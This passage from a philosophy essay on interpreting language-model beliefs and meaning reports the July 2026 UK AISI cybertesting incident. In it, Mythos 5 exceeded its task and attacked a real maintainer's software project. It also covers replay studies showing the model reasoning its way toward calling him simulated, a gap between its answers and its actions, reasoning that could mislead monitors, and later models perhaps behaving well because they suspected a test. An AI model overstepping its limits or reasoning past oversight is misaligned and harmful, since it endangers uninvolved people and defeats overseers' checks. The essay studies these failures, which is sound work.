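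*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because that requires the speaker to have certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. The paper rejects the reply that deferring to human speakers could take the place of these intentions. Bert's case shows why someone might reject it. He was willing to let his doctor correct his use of "arthritis", whereas a chat model that accepts a correction may only be producing the sort of apology that raters like. The paper accepts that people can still learn truths, and even gain knowledge, from the outputs.

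A model's sentence could be about Madrid even if the model has no intentions, just as a photocopied guidebook to Madrid is about Madrid though the photocopier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald develop this idea, comparing a language model to a library rather than a librarian. They argue that even a newly composed sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. Then they raise a difficulty. Suppose a model finds a fault in a user's program and calls it "the Tuesday bug", and both go on using the name. Nobody used the name for that fault before, so it can't inherit its reference from earlier text. If the model had beliefs and intentions, these would explain how the name came to stand for the fault. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretivist can accept this explanation without supposing that the model is conscious, or even intelligent.

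A defender of the library view could reply that the user gives the name its reference by adopting it. That works for this conversation, but less well if the model names the bug in its private working notes and uses the name there to find the right line of code. In any case, "Madrid" can refer to Madrid even if the model has no beliefs, so its reference is no evidence that the model has any. The bug's name is better evidence, because something has to connect the new name with the fault.

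Whether a word's meaning depends on the system's surroundings may not matter much for predicting what a model will do. Chalmers suggests that the interpreter can include facts about those surroundings when she has them, and otherwise replace the word with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water".

### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the limits of the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it attacked a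 software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were characters in the exercise rather than real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by replaying the episode without an internet connection, with another program inventing the responses. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those models use to continue long tasks, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

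With about four clarifications, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack just as often as before. With all 16, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs.

An interpreter can compare some possible beliefs and desires by giving them invented numbers, as with the umbrella. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the model. The expected loss from attacking is the model's credence that the maintainer is real multiplied by how bad it thinks hurting someone would be. The model will attack if that loss is less than 10.

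| | Credence that he is real: before, after clarifications | Badness of hurting a real person | Expected loss: before, after | Prediction after clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the clarifications, cares about harm | 0.1, 0.9 | 50 | 5, 45 | stops |
| Ignores the clarifications, cares about harm | 0.1, 0.1 | 50 | 5, 5 | continues |
| Believes the clarifications, cares little about harm | 0.1, 0.9 | 5 | 0.5, 4.5 | continues |

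The replay rules out the first pair, and so the innocent explanation that the model lacked information, but it doesn't decide between the other two. The model's answers favour the third pair because they describe the person as real, but its written reasoning during the attacks often favours the second because it describes him as simulated. Both are self-reports, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to verify either.

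In a further test, they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It refrained in 22 of 25 runs, up from none. This counts against a desire to finish the task whatever the instructions, and against a desire to hurt people for its own sake. It suggests the model also gives some weight to doing as it is told, which can be added to either of the remaining pairs.

Perhaps the model believed the maintainer was real but didn't use that belief. A man may know that his neighbour works nights and still start drilling at ten in the morning because he is thinking about the shelf, even though he would say at once, if asked, that she is asleep. Across the models that attacked in the replay, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the subject apparently never came up. On this interpretation, the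 model cares about harm and believes the clarifications, but fails to connect the two while it is working.

But that can't be all. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the runs with 16 clarifications, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had seen no good evidence for this. Its reasons were often bad. It inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. It sometimes took the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, though its developers had released it in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid reason and call the pattern motivated reasoning, because every type supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

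If they are right, none of the pairs in the table quite fits. In Lewis's simplified model, credences change only with evidence, and desires affect what someone does but not what they think is true. Here the desire to finish seems to affect the belief. An interpreter looking for reasonable attitudes will find this hard to accommodate. One looking for natural attitudes can accommodate it more easily, since people reason like this too, but she relies on a resemblance between the chat model and human beings that may be superficial.

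Truth charity assigns the model opposite beliefs in the original incident and the replay, which is odd because the same model wrote much the same things in both. In the original incident the maintainer was real, so an interpreter who wants the model's beliefs to be true should say it believed he was real. In the replay a program produced his responses, so she should say the model believed it was in a simulation. Neither answer helps her explain what the model did, and the second credits it with a true belief that it reached by bad reasoning, after the researchers had told it the opposite.

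Other models besides Mythos 5 show a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question. Just three models showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real. The questions and the continued task were also separate branches of a conversation, which may matter on Chalmers's view of quasi-agents. If each branch has its own quasi-agent, neither need have contradicted itself, and the answers of one are only indirect evidence about the other.

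This matters in practice because people also monitor models by reading their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own monitor would probably have missed one similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Good behaviour alone is no easier to interpret than bad behaviour. In a larger test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, while one later Anthropic model did so in 0.3% and another in none. The later models may care more about harm, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. A model that cares little about harm would behave just as well if it believed it was being tested and wanted to pass. To tell these explanations apart, the interpreter would need to see what the later models do when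 they don't suspect a test, and she can't establish whether they suspect one by asking them.
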